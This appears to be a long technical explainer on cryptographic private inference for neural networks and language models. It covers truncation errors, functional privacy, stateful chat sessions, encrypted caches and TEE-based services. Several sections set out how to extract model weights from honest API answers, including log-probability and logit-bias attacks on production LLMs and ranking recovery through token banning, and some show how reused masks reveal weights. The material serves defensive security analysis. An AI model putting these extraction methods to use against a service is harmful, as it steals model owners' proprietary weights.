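The protocol does not securely compute the trained neuron. It fails the correctness condition because the client gets −0.25 instead of 0. The client's simulator also fails, because it receives only the 0 and has to produce messages that add up to the real output. It cannot determine that output without the weights, which it is not given. With the weights (1, −1), for example, the trained neuron would also return 0, but the deployed one would return p(−3) = −0.125.

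Between −4 and 4, only y = −2 gives −0.25, so the client learns that w₁ + 4w₂ = −2. With ReLU, it would have learned only that the linear result was not positive.

If the functionality is defined with p instead of ReLU, the trusted party also returns −0.25 and the proof can be correct. FESC, the hybrid system for long documents, takes this approach. This is the right way to state the theorem, but it does not establish whether the deployed function reveals more than the trained one.

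### When an approximation reveals more than the exact answer

*Secure Multiparty Computation of Approximations* (Feigenbaum, Ishai and colleagues, 2006) gives an example of an approximation that is almost exact, but whose last bit shows whether one party's secret number is odd or even. A decimal digit can leak a secret in the same way. Suppose the toy neuron returns 1.002 instead of 1 for the input (3, 5), and the last digit always equals the first weight. The error is only 0.2%, but even if the protocol for computing 1.002 is flawless, the client can read off w₁ = 2 and solve 3·2 + 5w₂ = 1 to get w₂ = −1.

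Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore add a condition on the approximation itself. Let x stand for the secrets of all parties, including the weights. An approximation f̂ is functionally private with respect to f if there is an efficient algorithm S such that, for every x,

S(f(x)) ≈ f̂(x).

S receives only the exact answer, so the approximation cannot contain any other information about the secrets. Whenever two sets of secrets have the same exact answer, their approximate answers must also be indistinguishable. The polynomial neuron fails this test because the weights (2, −1) and (1, −1) both give 0 under ReLU, but −0.25 and −0.125 under p.

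Ordinary rounding can reveal information about the inputs that the exact output does not. Suppose two parties hold x and y and want log₁₀(xy). Each rounds its own logarithm down to three decimals, and they add the results. The inputs (1, 10) give 0 + 1 = 1, while (2, 5) give 0.301 + 0.698 = 0.999. The exact answer is 1 in both cases, so the rounding error reveals which of the two pairs the parties held.

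Rounding the sum more coarsely does not solve the problem. Rounding down to two decimals, for example, turns 1 into 1.00 but 0.999 into 0.99. Rounding to the nearest hundredth would make this pair equal, but other pairs would fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

Adding noise does work if the parties first compute the answer very accurately. To keep the total error below ε, Feigenbaum and colleagues compute f to within (ε/3)·2⁻ᵏ and add uniform noise between −ε/3 and ε/3. As with noise flooding, this reduces the statistical distance between two approximations of the same answer to about 2⁻ᵏ. The method works for any function the parties can efficiently compute to any precision they choose.

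Extra digits take much more work in private inference than in computing a logarithm. For k = 40, a network that needs 16 bits after the binary point would have to carry about 56. Multiplying two such numbers doubles this to about 112 bits, too many for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic.

### Dividing a shared number by 4

Multiplication also causes a problem at normal precision. With two binary digits after the point, a protocol stores each number as a count of quarters, so 3.25 becomes 13 and 0.25 becomes 1. The product of the stored numbers, 13, counts sixteenths. To get back to quarters, the parties must divide it by 4, a step called truncation. The exact quotient, 3.25, is not a whole number, so both 3 and 4 are acceptable results.

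*On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, describes a truncation method from SecureML that needs no messages. Party 0 holds a share a and party 1 holds a share b, which add up to 13 modulo 64. Party 0 divides a by 4 and rounds down. Party 1 divides 64 − b by 4, rounds down and subtracts the result from 64.

| Shares of 13 | Party 0's new share | Party 1's new share | Result modulo 64 |
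|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 47 | 7 | 64 − 4 = 60 | 3 |
| 16 and 61 | 4 | 64 − 0 = 64 | 4 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 64 − 14 = 50 | 51 |

The last result represents −13, which is far from 3.25. Party 1's calculation treats its share of 8 as −56, so party 0 would need a share of 69 for the two to sum to 13. Party 0 holds 5 instead, because shares wrap around at 64. Its share is therefore 64 too small, and dividing by 4 leaves the result 16 too small, at 3 − 16 = −13.

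There are 64 ways to share 13. After truncation, 39 of them give 3, 12 give 4, and 13 fail by giving 51 or 52. A positive number's chance of failure is its value divided by the modulus, so designers choose a modulus much larger than the numbers they expect. With a 32-bit modulus, truncating 13 would fail about three times in a billion.

### Why the rounding is hard to simulate

Even when truncation succeeds, the parties' existing shares determine which way it rounds. With shares of 30 and 47, for example, the exact quotient is 3.25 and the real protocol always returns 3. If the ideal functionality instead rounded at random, returning 4 with probability one quarter, anyone who compared the shares with the result could distinguish the real and ideal worlds. The simulator cannot correct this, because it has no control over how the trusted party rounds.

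The mismatch corresponds to a small leak. If the parties later reveal the result 3, party 0 can use its share, 30, to infer that the hidden number was 11, 12, 13 or 14. With independent random rounding, it could infer only that the number was between 9 and 15. The leak matters less while the truncated value stays in shares, as it does in a network's hidden layers.

According to *MaSTer*, by Zbudila, Pohle and colleagues, Li and other researchers raised this problem in 2023 for a related method, in which the parties add a random mask to the hidden number, reveal the sum and truncate it. In that method, the mask determines the rounding, and an attacker learns something about the mask.

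### Putting the error in the functionality or removing it

One repair is to let the trusted party make the same error as the protocol. It takes the shares 30 and 47 as well as the number they hide, and computes the protocol's result, 3. *SoK*, a survey and comparison of truncation methods by Harth-Kitzerow, Suresh and Carle, reports that Santos and others showed all the earlier random-rounding schemes to be provably secure under an alternative functionality. The protocols stay the same, but the security claim becomes weaker and more complicated because it now permits the small leak.

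In *A New Approach to Efficient and Secure Fixed-point Computation*, Frederiksen, Lindstrøm and colleagues also acknowledge that their truncation for n parties allows a small error and leaks about log₂ n of the lowest bits, or a single bit if the parties do extra multiplications. In return, the online phase runs 3.2 to 42 times faster than an earlier general method.

Exact truncation removes the dependence on the shares. The parties convert the hidden number into shared bits, drop the lowest bits and convert the rest back. The result is always 3, so an ordinary functionality is enough. However, the network still uses rounded numbers, so exact truncation does not make it a private approximation of the trained network.

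Exact truncation needs more messages but can work with a smaller modulus. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues compared the methods in a semi-honest three-party setting, and the table shows their results with 32-bit numbers. The accuracy column is for the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with five fractional bits, where the unencrypted network scored 81.74%.

| Truncation method | Accuracy | Time, ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 | Time, VGG-16 on ImageNet |
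|---|---|---|---|
| Local, as in the example | 18.36% | 5.07 s | 8.16 s |
| Random rounding with one spare bit | 81.05% | 5.68 s | 8.75 s |
| Exact with one spare bit | 80.86% | 11.92 s | 9.34 s |
| Exact | 80.86% | 21.95 s | 9.47 s |

Local truncation needed 64-bit numbers to match the unencrypted accuracy on ImageNet, which can remove its apparent speed advantage. With 64 bits, it took 19.28 seconds, about twice as long as exact truncation with 32 bits. On ResNet50, however, it took 8.12 seconds and was still faster than 32-bit exact truncation.

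Exact truncation did so well partly because ReLU also requires extracting bits from the hidden numbers, so the parties can do both steps together. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, this reduced total communication from 1,305 to 1,039 megabytes. The ImageNet accuracy figures come from only 128 images, so a single image changes them by 0.8 percentage points.

Random rounding with one spare bit avoids the large failures and is nearly as fast as the local method. Its small rounding errors still depend on the parties' masks, so the proof must use a functionality that includes those errors.

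### Accuracy figures from the wrong random numbers

Some published accuracy figures did not describe the function a secure protocol would compute. The paper on Piranha, a framework for private inference on graphics processors, recommended 64-bit numbers with 26 binary digits after the point. With five more digits before the point, each number has 31 digits, and a product can have 62. The largest products then have about a one-in-four chance of failure.

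Zhou and colleagues found that these failures had not shown up in Piranha's experiments because the code used the fixed number 2²⁶ where the protocol called for a random mask. Adding 2²⁶ does not make a positive 62-bit number wrap around, so the large error never occurred. A known mask also hides nothing, so the protocol needs a random one for security. When they put random masks into the two-party version, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

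| Network and dataset | Fixed number | Random masks | Random masks, truncating before multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 69.63% | 12.74% | 69.62% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 88.31% | 10.60% | 88.29% |
| AlexNet, Tiny-ImageNet | 26.39% | 0.45% | 26.35% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 54.89% | 0.43% | 54.92% |

Their fix, shown in the last column, shortens both numbers before multiplying them, so the product stays well below the modulus. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues found this equivalent to ordinary truncation with half as many digits after the point. The good results therefore suggest that fewer than 26 digits are enough for these networks.

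Training can also affect how often truncation fails. Harth-Kitzerow and colleagues trained ResNet50 with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Local truncation then nearly matched the accuracy of unencrypted inference, using 32-bit numbers with six digits after the point. Without weight decay, it did not do so with any number of digits.

These experiments test only whether the deployed network predicts as well as the trained one. A network could match the original's accuracy and still violate functional privacy, because the low-order digits of its outputs could reveal something about the weights.

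### Errors that a cheating server may add in MaSTer

Rounding errors also make it harder to detect cheating. MaSTer is a truncation protocol for three servers, one of which may be malicious. Suppose the servers split 13 into 33, 61 and 47, which add up to 141, or 13 modulo 64. Server A holds 33 and 61, B holds 61 and 47, and C holds 47 and 33.

The servers truncate the number in two ways. For the result they will use, A adds its two pieces to get 30, and the other share is 47, which gives 3. As a check, C adds its two pieces to get 16, and B uses 61, which gives 4. The results differ by 1 even though all three servers have been honest, so the check has to accept differences of −1, 0 and 1.

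A malicious server A can exploit this tolerance. If it adds 2 to its share, the result becomes 5, which differs from the check value by 1, so B and C accept it. If it adds 3, the difference is 2 and they abort. Even adding 2 risks an abort, because B and C would have rejected the result if the two honest results had agreed.

MaSTer's ideal functionality includes both kinds of error. The trusted party computes the rounding from the three pieces and lets a malicious server A add an error that passes the check. The proof therefore accounts for what A can do, but it does not show how much these errors can change a network's final answer.

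Zbudila and colleagues added errors of 1 or 2 to every truncation in a five-layer network that classifies heartbeats. The network's confidence changed by around 0.001 with 16 binary digits after the point and around 0.01 with 13. Changes of this size would affect the predicted class only when two classes were almost tied. But the experiment did not test errors chosen to cause the most damage, and the researchers called for further study.

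Three of them, Zbudila, Abidin and Preneel (2025), later took up that question in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on the MaSTer Truncation Protocol*, where they tried three strategies for making a network misclassify its input. The accompanying code, KULeuven-COSIC's *MaSTer Attack*, covers attacks based on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network) and on optimisation. Its data include handwritten digits, photographs, heartbeats and voices.

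Zbudila and colleagues found that the attacker's influence was negligible under realistic constraints, though some settings and network designs were more vulnerable. They concluded that MaSTer is robust in practice. This result is reassuring for the networks they tested, but a better attack could do more damage, and the security proof would still hold because the ideal functionality permits the errors. A service that uses MaSTer should therefore test its own network at the precision it plans to use.

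## Repeated queries and conversations with state

A proof for a single query guarantees that the client learns nothing beyond its answer. A client that sends a hundred queries collects a hundred answers and may learn whatever they reveal together. If the protocol stays secure when the parties run it repeatedly, a simulator can reproduce the client's view of all q runs from the list

(x₁, f(W, x₁)), …, (x_q, f(W, x_q)).

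The definition puts no limit on what the client can work out from this list.

A client can learn both weights of the toy neuron, 2 and −1, from permitted answers. The query (1, 0) returns 2, and (0, −1) returns 1, the second weight with its sign flipped. A client that tried (0, 1) first would get 0, because ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, and would then try (0, −1). The client needs at most two queries per weight, even if the protocol is perfectly secure and the client never alters a message.

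### Extracting networks from honest answers

In a deeper network, the client cannot get the weights directly from the answers, but each ReLU creates a bend in the output as the input changes. If the client enters (t, 1) and gradually raises t, the toy neuron's output stays at 0 until t reaches 0.5, then rises by 2 for each unit of t. In a larger network, the client can use the positions of these bends to find each neuron's weights up to a common factor. The client must also find the sign, which determines the side of the bend on which the neuron is active.

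*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces this approach to Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. In 2020 they recovered weights from raw scores with a manageable number of queries, but finding the signs took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and others found a way to avoid the exponential time in 2024.

A service that returns only class labels is harder to attack, because the client must look for bends in the boundary between two classes. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and were trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs, though the rate could differ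 on real images.

Ito and colleagues' advance was to find the signs from less data. The previous method combined measurements from 100 to 1,000 points where a neuron's bend meets a class boundary, and its inventors had tested it on trained networks only with access to the internals. The new method uses about 50 points per neuron, which the attacker has usually collected already. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, it found 506 of 510 signs correctly.

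These networks are tiny, and depth still makes extraction difficult. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) points out that some neurons switch so rarely that observing a switch becomes exponentially harder with depth. It proposes recovering these neurons' weights from deeper layers instead, a technique that Ito and colleagues use.

The attack assumes that the attacker can enter arbitrary numbers. Private inference makes this assumption more realistic, because a server that sees only ciphertexts cannot detect and reject inputs that look nothing like a picture. The same applies to a language model whose client converts tokens into numbers itself, since the client could enter numbers that match no token.

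### Extracting the last layer of a language model

A language model's last layer turns a hidden list of h numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has three tokens, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third score is then always the sum of the first two. A client that sees enough score lists can detect this pattern and infer that h is 2.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this idea on OpenAI's models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Slightly more than h full score lists reveal the hidden dimension h and the last layer's weights, up to an unknown h × h transformation. Extracting the layer cost $4 for the model ada and $12 for babbage, and they estimated $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5. The attack relied on the service returning the logarithms of token probabilities and letting users add a bias to the scores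 of chosen tokens. OpenAI and Google then restricted these features.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, assume the client sees only the log-probability of each token the model picks, a restriction they believe most commercial providers now impose. However, *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose the top 20 scores. Across 32 open models, Ellis and colleagues estimated h with an average error of 23%, but did not recover any weights. The attack typically needed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $4 million at $10 per million tokens.

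Withholding probabilities does not always protect a model's weights. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) approximately recovered the last layer of a small model from complete rankings of its vocabulary. If an interface lets clients ban tokens, a client can also obtain the ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and seeing which comes next. Limiting the ranking to a few hundred tokens made the recovered weights less accurate than those of a similar public model.

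Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that an attacker who can add biases and see which token the model chooses can recover two tokens' scores exactly in at most 52 queries. Floating-point formats store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so adding a bias rounds a score by an amount that depends on its size. The attacker uses this rounding to work out both scores from which of the two tokens the model chooses. Protocols that compute on whole-number shares do not have this rounding pattern, but a client that can set biases could still use the older methods.

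| What the client receives | What attackers recovered |
|---|---|
| Class labels | All active neurons of small ReLU networks (Ito and colleagues) |
| Sampled tokens, each with its log-probability | An estimate of h (Ellis and colleagues) |
| Tokens, with biases the client chooses | A small model's last layer, up to a transformation (Chen and Gong) |
| Complete rankings | An approximate last layer (Finlayson and colleagues) |
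| Several log-probabilities, with biases | A nearly exact last layer, up to a transformation (Carlini and colleagues) |

### A private GPT that returns the whole distribution

The functionality's output therefore matters as much as the cryptography. One of ten class labels carries at most 3.3 bits, and one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, while a full distribution over that vocabulary contains 32,000 numbers. If the client gets only the top five tokens with their probabilities, and these add up to 90%, it does not know how the other 10% is divided among the remaining tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that this hidden share is the largest possible statistical distance between two distributions consistent with the response.

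Li, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes*, describe a hybrid protocol that gives the client full distributions. The client uses a small public model to draft several tokens. The two parties then run the private model on all the drafts at once, which takes little longer than running it on one. If the public model gave a token probability q and the private model gives it p, the client rejects it with probability

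max(0, 1 − p/q).

When the client first rejects a token, it receives the private model's distribution for that position and draws a replacement from an adjusted version. If it rejects none, it receives the distribution for the next position. The accepted text follows the private model's distribution exactly, and generation is 2.1 to 6 times faster.

Li and colleagues count the distribution as permitted output, so their security argument is consistent. Standard decoding usually reveals the top five probabilities for each token. If the client accepts eight drafts, standard decoding would have shown it 45 probabilities over nine positions, while the new protocol shows it 32,000 for one position. Their claim that the client learns less under the new protocol therefore does not hold.

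In exact arithmetic, those distributions would be enough for the attack by Carlini and colleagues. Vicuna-7B, one of the private models tested, has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so an attacker would need about 4,100 decoding steps. At two to six tokens per step, that is roughly 40 to 120 answers of 200 tokens. The protocol's limited precision may hinder the attack, because it rounds very small probabilities to zero and the attack needs their logarithms. But the security proof does not rely on this rounding and would still hold if a later version used more digits.

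Honest clients also copy the private model to a mild degree. Li and colleagues suggest that the client train its public model on the private model's answers to public text, so that it drafts better. About a million tokens were enough, at a cost of roughly $10. On a task of writing database queries, this training raised the share of accepted drafts from 24% to 61% for a public model about a hundredth the size of Vicuna.

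### A trusted party with a memory

In a conversation, each answer depends on earlier turns as well as on the latest message. The trusted party then needs a memory, and its functionality can use three commands:

1. **Setup.** The model owner submits the weights W, which the trusted party stores.
2. **Query.** The client submits a session number and a message xₜ. The trusted party computes (yₜ, sₜ) = f(W, sₜ₋₁, xₜ), replaces the old state sₜ₋₁ with sₜ, and gives the answer yₜ to the client and the leakage Lₜ to the server.
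3. **End.** The client closes the session and the trusted party erases its state.

The server's simulator receives W and L₁, L₂ and so on, but none of the messages. A leakage function that looks harmless for one turn can reveal more over a conversation, because the server learns the length and time of every message in order.

Suppose the toy neuron keeps a running sum of its inputs as its state. A client enters (3, 5) and gets 1. If it then enters (1, 0), the sum is (4, 5) and the answer is 3. In a new session, (1, 0) should give 2. If the server failed to erase the state and a second client got 3 instead, that client could infer that the earlier inputs had contributed 1. A security proof that considers each query separately would not cover this mistake.

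The End command is difficult to enforce because a server can keep copies of everything it has stored. If the state is encrypted under the client's key, the client can make those copies unreadable by destroying the key. If the client keeps the key, someone who later steals it could read past conversations. A malicious server could also continue from an old state, which the functionality forbids, so a protocol secure against such servers must include a proof that each turn uses the latest state.

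### CryptoGen and its encrypted cache

A transformer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in a key-value cache so that it can reuse them for every later token without recomputing them. *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoGen, a hybrid system that keeps this cache encrypted on the server while the client holds the secret key. For a text of 512 tokens, one transformer block took 65.55 seconds with CryptoGen and 225.7 seconds with BOLT, which had to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

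The server cannot read the cache, but it always has the exact length of the text because it uses the number of tokens so far to calculate the next free position. Each ciphertext has 8,192 slots and each key takes up 64, so one ciphertext holds the keys for 128 tokens. Zhang and colleagues claim to hide the content of the tokens, but do not define a functionality that lists the token count as leakage.

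Noise builds up in the encrypted cache, so the server occasionally refreshes it with the client's help. The server subtracts a random mask and sends the result to the client, who decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it back. The server then adds the mask back. It can't measure the noise exactly without the secret key, so it estimates the noise from the operations it has run. If the estimate depends only on those operations, the timing of a refresh reveals nothing about the text beyond its length.

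The refresh is a weak point for the model owner. The client decrypts ciphertexts whose noise depends on the weights, and the steps Zhang and colleagues list include a mask but no noise flooding. They assume semi-honest parties, so they also do not consider a client that alters the cache before returning it, which would affect every later token.

Zhang and colleagues tested continuations of a single prompt. If a service kept the cache between messages, the server could link all the turns of a conversation, because it would have to load the right cache each time. Alternatively, the client could resend the whole conversation with every message. The server would then not need to store anything between turns, but would have to process the old text again. Separate conversations need not be linkable if the client uses new keys and an anonymous connection for each. Reusing the evaluation keys would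 avoid a large upload but let the server recognise the client.

### What stored state can reveal

Some models replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that they update with every token. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested how much an observer could learn from such a state without seeing any text. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented personal histories, each containing one of four private conditions. The observer could read 8,192 numbers from the unencrypted state, or 0.174% of it, as might happen when a service moves the state between machines.

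After training on other people's histories, the observer identified the condition in 83.6% of cases in one run and 89.1% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. After 24 more turns about public matters, it was still right 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% for matched histories without the secret. Deleting the original message from the visible conversation would not have removed this trace.

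A weaker observer had an ordinary account on a machine with a shared graphics processor. It sent public follow-up requests to the victim's session and measured the whole processor's power consumption. It did not see the answers and had no access to the session's state. Its estimates of the victim's age were off by 9.64 years on average, a small improvement over the 11.33 years from always guessing the median.

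Fu and colleagues studied unencrypted states, so their results do not break systems such as FESC, which keep the state in ciphertexts or shares. The results do show that a service has to protect the state as carefully as the prompt. Fu and colleagues advise clearing or recomputing the state when a session ends. One advantage of an encrypted recurrent state over a cache is that its size stays the same, although the server can still count the updates.

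### What the parties must never reuse

Long conversations use up a lot of randomness, because every generated token requires another run of the network. A 200-token answer needs 200 sets of masks for each masked step. Reusing a set would save preprocessing but break the security proof, which assumes fresh randomness in every run.

If the server reuses its mask, the client can recover the weights. With a mask of 15, the input (0, 0) gives the client 0 − 15, or 49 modulo 64. The input (1, 0) gives 2 − 15, or 51. The difference is 2, the first weight. The input (0, 1) gives 48, and the difference from 49 is −1, the second weight. ReLU does not prevent this because the client sees these numbers before the ReLU step. CryptoGen's refresh also needs new masks, because the difference between two versions of the cache would otherwise reveal what the model had added.

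A client that reuses a mask exposes the differences between its inputs. If two prompts differ in one word, the server can see which word changed because the difference is zero everywhere else. Beaver triples are single-use for the same reason.

Reusing a garbled circuit is unsafe for another reason. The client should have only one of the two labels for each input bit. Suppose it enters the share 50 in one run and 47 in the next. In binary, these are 110010 and 101111, which differ in four bits. If the server used the same circuit for both runs, the client would have both labels for those four bits and could evaluate the circuit on 16 inputs instead of two. The results could reveal the server's share.

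Using one mask for several values can be safe if the client sees only one of them. Li and colleagues mask all 32,000 scores for a drafted token with the same random number, but the client obtains just one masked score through oblivious transfer. If it obtained two, it would learn the difference between them. A client that disconnects after receiving a masked value and tries again must therefore not get a second value under the same mask.

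Encryption keys can be reused across queries, as long as each encryption uses new random numbers and error terms. The server can also reuse its prepared weights and any commitment to them.

### Query limits, rounding and differential privacy

A provider can reduce what honest answers reveal only by changing the functionality, for example by limiting the number of queries, rounding the answers or adding noise. The trusted party in the proof must then do the same.

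A limit of a million tokens per client would make the attack by Ellis and colleagues impractical, but it would hardly hinder one that needs 4,100 full distributions. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of biased queries for each prompt. They warned that the provider would have to keep records on all users, and pool those records to stop people with several accounts, which creates a privacy risk. An encrypted service could not easily apply a per-prompt limit, because the server cannot detect whether two prompts are the same. It can count a client's queries, but normally only by recognising the client across sessions.

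Rounding slows extraction but often does not prevent it. Suppose the toy neuron rounds its answers to the nearest ten, so (1, 0) returns 0 instead of 2. The client can enter (t, 0) and search for the value of t where the answer jumps from 0 to 10. This happens at t = 2.5, where the unrounded answer is 5, so the weight is 5/2.5 = 2. If the client starts with the range 0 to 10 and halves it with each query, it can locate the jump to within 0.01 in ten queries. Returning only a label is an extreme form of rounding, and Ito and colleagues still extracted small networks from labels.

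A client can also average out random noise by repeating its queries. With differential privacy, the provider can track how much each answer weakens the protection. If each answer satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a hundred answers together satisfy it with ε = 10. The probability of an outcome could then differ by a factor of up to about 22,000 between neighbouring cases, so the provider has to add more noise or stop answering.

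Differential privacy is better suited to protecting training data than weights. If the owner trains the model so that its weights hardly depend on any one person's record, the guarantee for that record holds however many queries the model later answers. To hide the weights completely, the service would have to give nearly the same answers whichever model it ran, which would make it useless. A provider that mainly wants to protect its weights should therefore first return only the label or token the client needs, then set a query limit that rules out the known attacks on that output.

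## Choosing a trust model for a real deployment

An organisation cannot choose a private inference system by its published running time alone, because two equally fast systems may hide different information from different parties. In October 2026, Das and colleagues examined 62 transformer systems and found that a reader could directly compare the main results of only one of the 1,891 possible pairs.

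### Why published systems are hard to compare

Of the 62 systems, 49 hide both the input and the weights, and the other 13 hide only one of them. Fifty-five of the 62 assume semi-honest parties.

The systems differ more in who takes part. There are 27 two-party protocols, 16 client–server systems, six systems with several servers, six with a helper and seven with some other arrangement. To check their own readings, Das and colleagues had a language model extract the same facts from each paper. Its answers matched theirs on what is hidden in 94% of the papers and on how the parties may behave in 87%, but on who takes part in only 63%. Some disagreements came from damaged text or from the model's tendency not to infer unstated facts. Even so, a buyer could easily misjudge whom a system requires its users to trust.

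Some papers include leakage of metadata such as text length or traffic volume in their security definition, some explicitly exclude it, and others don't mention it. A buyer should assume that a system leaks any metadata its designers don't discuss.

Das and colleagues count two systems as comparable only if they match on eight points, including the protected assets, the threat model, the type of model and which overheads the designers counted. Only 395 pairs run the same type of workload. Requiring equal faithfulness to the original network leaves 277, and differences in the threat model rule out another 208. Only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, passes every test, and one of the two papers includes a reimplementation of the other's system. Even these two papers differ on whether the running time includes the user's own preparation. If every unreported detail counted as a match, 93 pairs would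 pass, still under 5% of all pairs.

A buyer should first decide what to hide, from whom, and what behaviour to defend against, then compare speeds only among systems that meet those requirements.

### Bel-0 and its shared key

Belfort released Bel-0 on 30 November 2026 as a research preview. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, so only the user's data needs to be kept private. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the server runs the whole model on ciphertexts, and the device decrypts the answer.

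In the launch statement, De Poorter promises that only the user has the key to the answer, which keeps the data hidden from Belfort and its cloud provider. But on its limitations page, Belfort says that all users of the preview share one secret key, and that its appendix gives the seed used to generate that key. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext can therefore decrypt it, including Belfort, which receives every ciphertext. The launch statement describes the planned system, not the preview. Both documents do warn users to enter only test data.

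The shared key also invalidates the usual security proof. In that proof, the simulator for the server's view encrypts zeros instead of the real input, which works only if the server cannot tell the two ciphertexts apart. A server that has the key can decrypt both. Users of the preview therefore rely on Belfort not to decrypt their inputs, much as they would trust an ordinary hosted service with their data.

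Belfort chose a shared key because the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key. Testers have already run the system with their own keys, and Belfort plans to have each user or organisation generate its own key on its own device. The launch statement would then be accurate. Each user would have to upload the 45 gigabytes once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits per second.

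Giving each user a separate key would also make users easier to track. The server must load the matching evaluation keys for each request, so it could link all requests made under one key even if the user's network address changed. If a company's employees shared a key, the server could not use it to tell them apart, but any employee who obtained a colleague's ciphertext could decrypt it.

Even if the prompt is encrypted, the server sees when a request arrives, where it comes from and how large it is. The client software sees the prompt before encryption and holds the key, so a malicious update could send either to someone else.

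Bel-0 also provides no proof of correct computation, so the server could run a different model and still return a valid ciphertext. Belfort rightly points out that conventional cloud AI services offer no such proof either. But a conventional provider can check its own answers for faults, while under encryption only the user can.

Belfort plans for its next models to have 27 and 70 billion parameters. If it keeps their weights secret, it will also need circuit privacy, because the noise in the returned ciphertexts could reveal those weights.

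### Services that rely on attested hardware

Other services decrypt the prompt on the server inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the general term for a secure enclave. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which code is running, and the client checks it against fingerprints of the expected code before sending anything. The TEE takes the place of the trusted party in the ideal world, so users have to trust the hardware and the code running inside it.

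Cohere's *Security Model* describes the encrypted version of Model Vault, which is designed to keep prompts and responses from Cohere itself, the cloud provider, the network and other customers. Cohere's code is open to inspection, but some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies is not. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and which version is running, but not that it is free of flaws. With Intel processors, Intel also runs the service that checks the attestations, so the client relies on one company both to make the chip and to confirm that it is genuine. Cohere offers an optional way to check Intel's service.

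OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system keeps prompts and responses encrypted inside attested hardware so that OpenAI's own engineers cannot read them. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, looks for misuse across a customer's related requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. However, OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

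These alerts are leakage, because they depend on what the customer wrote. Suppose there are 20 categories, each with three levels of severity. Including "no alert", a check has 61 possible results and reveals at most 5.9 bits. This is far less than a whole prompt would reveal, but an alert for self-harm may reveal what the user wanted to keep private. A security definition for such a service has to list the alerts in L.

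Attested hardware makes this kind of monitoring possible. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that tools such as encryption and attestation can improve safety and privacy together. A server using homomorphic encryption could run a misuse check on the encrypted data, but it could not read the result without the client's help.

Storage rules offer a different kind of protection. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for businesses using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic announced an alternative in September that stores the data in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys and sends alerts to the customer. Neither arrangement by itself hides a prompt while the model is processing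 it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers that stage, but it describes a design rather than an available service. It considers a data owner, a model owner and a service provider who do not trust one another, and assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. All three parties must be able to inspect the code inside, and none should build it unchecked, because a model owner could add code that copies prompts and a service provider could add code that copies weights. The paper's main solution is a reproducible build, which lets each party compile the source itself and confirm that it gets the same program.

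The proposed program can load many different models, so attesting to the program does not show which weights it loaded unless the program also checks them against a published commitment.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) separates flaws in the underlying hardware and platform from mistakes by those who build on them. It describes two incidents from November 2026 that involved such mistakes. One provider's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At another provider, an attacker exploited a flaw in the model-serving software inside the TEE to run malicious code there.

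Outside reviews help but can miss such problems. Volunteers had warned that the second provider's control functions required no password, but did not find the two flaws that made the attack possible. Miller also describes a reseller whose server could replace the key used to encrypt answers and then read the answers. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed this.

In an attested service, a bug in the server's code can expose prompts because they are readable inside the TEE. A fully encrypted service avoids this risk because its server computes on ciphertexts and does not hold the decryption key. However, Bel-0 cannot show which program the server ran, whereas attestation can.

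| System | Meant to exclude | What users must trust | Main remaining risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bel-0 with individual keys | Belfort and its cloud provider | The encryption and the client software | Wrong answers; time, size and origin of requests |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Cohere, the cloud provider, the network | Processor and GPU makers, Intel's attestation service, the code and build process, the client's own machine | Side channels, physical attacks, traffic patterns, loss of service |
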